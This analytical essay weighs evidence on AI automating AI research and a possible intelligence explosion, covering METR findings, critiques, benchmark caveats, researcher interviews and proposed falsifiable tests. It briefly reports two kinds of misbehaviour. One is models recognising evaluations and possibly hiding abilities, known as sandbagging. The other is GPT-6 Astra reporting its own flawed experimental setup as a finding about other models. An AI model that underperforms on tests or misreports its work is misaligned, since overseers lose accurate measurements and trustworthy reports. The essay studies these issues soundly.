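Most of the methods in the table also predict only when AI will be able to take over AI research. They would give much the same dates if progress then slowed down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore treats METR's findings as strong evidence for early automation and moderate evidence for an explosion. Davidson follows the feedback loop link by link:

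- **From better models to more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The index rose by about two years' worth of normal progress, and AI's contribution to research grew much more than that would have led Davidson to expect.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** This link looks only slightly stronger. Progress sped up although training compute grew no faster, so extra labour clearly helps. But the experiment can't show whether compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
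- **From more research effort to better models.** This link looks a bit stronger, because progress seems to have become easier in late 2025 for reasons other than AI.

Even people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up have to explain it. If AI added little labour, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the last link. Davidson allows one exception, if hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster, and Tadepalli thinks something close to this happened.

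Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved towards earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Anyone who expected METR to find a doubling should hardly have reacted when it did. A large reaction makes sense only for someone with good reason to distrust the companies' accounts.

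### The case that the evidence is weak

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that there has been no case of sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that this should make people more sceptical. The paper adds that self-improvement experiments plateau after a cycle or two, that human researchers conceived every major advance of 2023–2025, and that performance has risen smoothly with compute, with no inflection point. It also reports that annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

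Most of the sixty years without an intelligence explosion provide almost no evidence about whether one will happen, because no machine could yet do research. In 1985 or 2005, someone who expected an explosion eventually and someone who never expected one would both have predicted none that year. The likelihood ratio for those years is therefore about 1, and only the last year or two can provide much evidence.

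El Louadi's charts are also weaker evidence than they look. The smooth line without an inflection point shows predicted performance, calculated from the growth of training compute with a fixed formula, rather than measured performance. It couldn't have bent upwards even if AI had been improving itself. The gains on MMLU do fall, but gains on any percentage score fall as it nears its maximum.

Several of the paper's other claims were reasonable in November 2025, and some still are.

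| Claim in November 2025 | Evidence a year later | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has observed sustained, open-ended self-improvement | In the best experiments, gains shrink from round to round | Yes |
| Gains stop after one or two cycles | MetaRSI-v1 was still improving slightly in its fifth round | No, but the gains do fade |
| Human researchers conceive the major advances | METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of training by itself | Mostly |
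| The trend shows no inflection point | Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before | No, at least for one company |
| Models are still narrow | Leading models outperform typical people at learning unfamiliar games | No |

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly. They also think benchmark scores are weak evidence of usefulness. Passing a bar exam, for instance, doesn't show that a model can practise law.

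The ordinary growth in the economic data fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well but is only weak evidence for it, because an explosion that began inside a few AI companies could take years to show up in those data. Rapid capability gains at companies that have stopped adding staff and compute would be harder to reconcile with that view.

### Can the hypothesis fail?

Another objection is that a hypothesis with movable dates can't fail. The AI Futures Project's record gives this some support. In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding around the start of 2027. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its lead writers, gave a median forecast of late 2029 for AI that replaces a company's software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median to mid-2028. In November, the team expected the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

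The threshold moved as well as the date. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI able to replace the engineers would need an 80% time horizon of three years. In April he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The correction may have been sensible, but he was using the evidence to lower the standard it had to meet. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded that they didn't know which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift.

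The group replies that forecasts should change with new evidence, and that its own have moved in both directions. It also grades its past predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

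Even an honest grade can depend on choices made after the prediction, such as which curve to compare the results with. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. A reader with only the published curve would have recorded a clear miss.

Dated probabilities solve part of the problem, because they let a forecaster lose credibility gradually. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and another gives 10%. If it arrives by then, the odds of the first person's view relative to the second's rise by a factor of 5. If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. One miss would not refute the first person, but a series of them would. Sceptics need to give dates too, because "it will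 take decades" is as hard to refute in 2026 as "it will come eventually".

### Do test scores measure research ability?

The reasoning so far depends on higher scores meaning more ability to do research. Epoch AI has checked this by giving models tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (summarised by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

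In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Errors like this can waste more time than the AI saves.

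*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious handicap in a system that has to choose its own improvements.

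These results are strong evidence that AI can't yet replace a research organisation's staff. They are much weaker evidence against AI speeding up their work, because a model that gets two-thirds of a task right can still save an expert time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

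Results on paid freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a real freelance project is as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. This ability is growing quickly, but from a level far below what most benchmarks would suggest.

New versions of old tests can also change which model looks best. Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, wrote new tasks for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Five models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 came last of the five on the original, with 78.6%, and first on the extended version, with 65.3%. Harder tasks could explain the general drop, but not the change in order. The other four models had probably benefited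 more from some familiarity with the public tasks.

### From under 1% to 100% in half a year

Scores rose most sharply in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, uses visual puzzles. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

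| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

A percentage score rises slowly while a test is far too hard, then quickly, then slowly again, so even steady progress produces a short, steep rise on each new benchmark. Such a rise is therefore roughly as likely under steady progress as under an intelligence explosion, which makes it weak evidence for either. For the same models, ARC-AGI-3 scores alone might suggest that an explosion had begun in July, while ARC-AGI-2 scores alone would suggest that OpenAI's progress had almost stopped.

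Much of the score also depends on the test setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from an adapted setup.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra still needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would keep their advantage in learning from little experience. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a researcher often has to decide which goal is worth pursuing. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence and is considering how to test recursive self-improvement in a later benchmark.

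### Models that recognise a test

Scores can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people. A model that recognizes a test might hide an ability, or avoid a shortcut it would take in ordinary work.

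If models sometimes hide an ability, failing a test is weaker evidence about that ability than passing it. Suppose a model that can do a task normally fails the test 5% of the time, and one that can't do it fails 95% of the time. A failure is 19 times as likely from the model that lacks the ability. If capable models sometimes hold back, so that they fail 30% of the time, the ratio drops to about 3. A pass is still good evidence of the ability if the model didn't cheat.

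The measured rate of improvement would still be about right if every generation of models held back equally on evaluations. But if newer models held back more, measured progress would be slower than actual progress, and an acceleration could go unnoticed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When two pieces of evidence are independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios, but benchmark results are seldom independent. If a company trains a model heavily on software tasks, the model's scores will rise on many coding tests at once, and so will an index that combines those tests.

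Suppose two benchmarks in the earlier example both show a clear speed-up. Treating them as independent would raise the probability of an explosion from 38% to 53% and cut that of steady progress from 21% to 6%. If both scores rose because of the same new training data, the second benchmark would add no evidence, and the probabilities should stay at 38% and 21%.

A combined score can also hide differences that matter. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The software score is probably a better predictor of how much a model will help AI researchers, although Epoch's trial shows that it isn't enough either.

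It is a mistake to search many benchmarks and report only the most exciting one. If progress is steady and each of ten independent trends has a 15% chance of falsely showing a speed-up, there is an 80% chance that at least one will. So finding one speed-up is almost as likely under steady progress as under an explosion.

### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts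 about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and 15 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, usually expecting ideas to be harder for AI.

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had watched progress firsthand and remembered earlier objections that proved wrong. They also had more to gain from optimism, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where taking an intelligence explosion seriously can damage one's reputation. So neither group judges the evidence neutrally, and agreement within a group is weaker evidence than the number of people agreeing would suggest.

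The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through papers on self-improvement and others through personal contacts. One person developed the themes, and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026 appeared.

The study is most useful for its record of what would change people's minds. One company researcher named a 40-hour time horizon and guessed that reaching it would take about five more doublings, or 20 months at an assumed pace of one every four months. Reports on METR's November results suggest that models reached it about half a year early. Other participants wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, judge research ideas in a field it hadn't trained on, or invent a new training method and confirm that it works on a large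 model. Any of these results would show that AI can do research, but not that its progress will keep accelerating.

### Tests to fix in advance

A forecaster in the study pointed out that the more precisely one defines a threshold in any such list, the further it tends to move from what one cares about. Using several precise tests that could fail for different reasons reduces this problem.

The thresholds below are proposals, fixed in December 2026. Each comparison has to use the same method throughout. A test is void if its benchmark saturates or if developers deliberately slow down. The first test is also void if research staff or experiment compute grows faster than before.

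| Observable | Threshold | Date | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in Anthropic's capabilities index | At least 1.5 times as large in 2027 as in 2026 | End of 2027 | Strong evidence for an explosion over both a jump and steady progress | Favours a jump or steady progress over an explosion |
| METR's 50% time horizon on one fixed set of tasks | Doubles in under 60 days on average during 2027 | End of 2027 | Counts heavily against steady progress, but a second jump could explain it as well as an explosion | Some evidence against an explosion, and little help in choosing between the others |
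| Epoch AI's trial on its own work | One model meets the employee standard on every research task | End of 2027 | Slightly favours an explosion, but steady progress or a jump could also get there | Makes an explosion in 2028 less likely, with little effect on the other two |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Outside auditors confirm that a company's AI meets the AI Futures Project's definition | End of 2027 | Counts against steady progress at the old pace, but doesn't separate an explosion from a large jump | Counts against the group's dates, but only weakly against a later explosion |
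| Swap test on three successive models from one company | Each is better than the last at building a small model from the same start, by a growing margin | End of 2028 | Favours an explosion, and neither a jump nor steady progress gives much reason to expect it | Evidence against an explosion, and compatible with both rivals |
| Training compute needed for a fixed score, with growth in staff and experiment compute held to the baseline | Falls at least ninefold in 2028, against a baseline of threefold a year, and by a larger factor in 2029 | End of 2029 | Strong evidence for an explosion over both rivals | Favours a jump if only the 2028 condition holds, and steady progress if the fall stays near threefold |
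| US labour productivity | Grows at least 5% a year for two years running | End of 2030 | Shows that AI may be transforming the economy, which a large jump could do as well as an explosion, but steady progress probably couldn't so soon | Says little about any of the three, because the economy may lag behind AI research |
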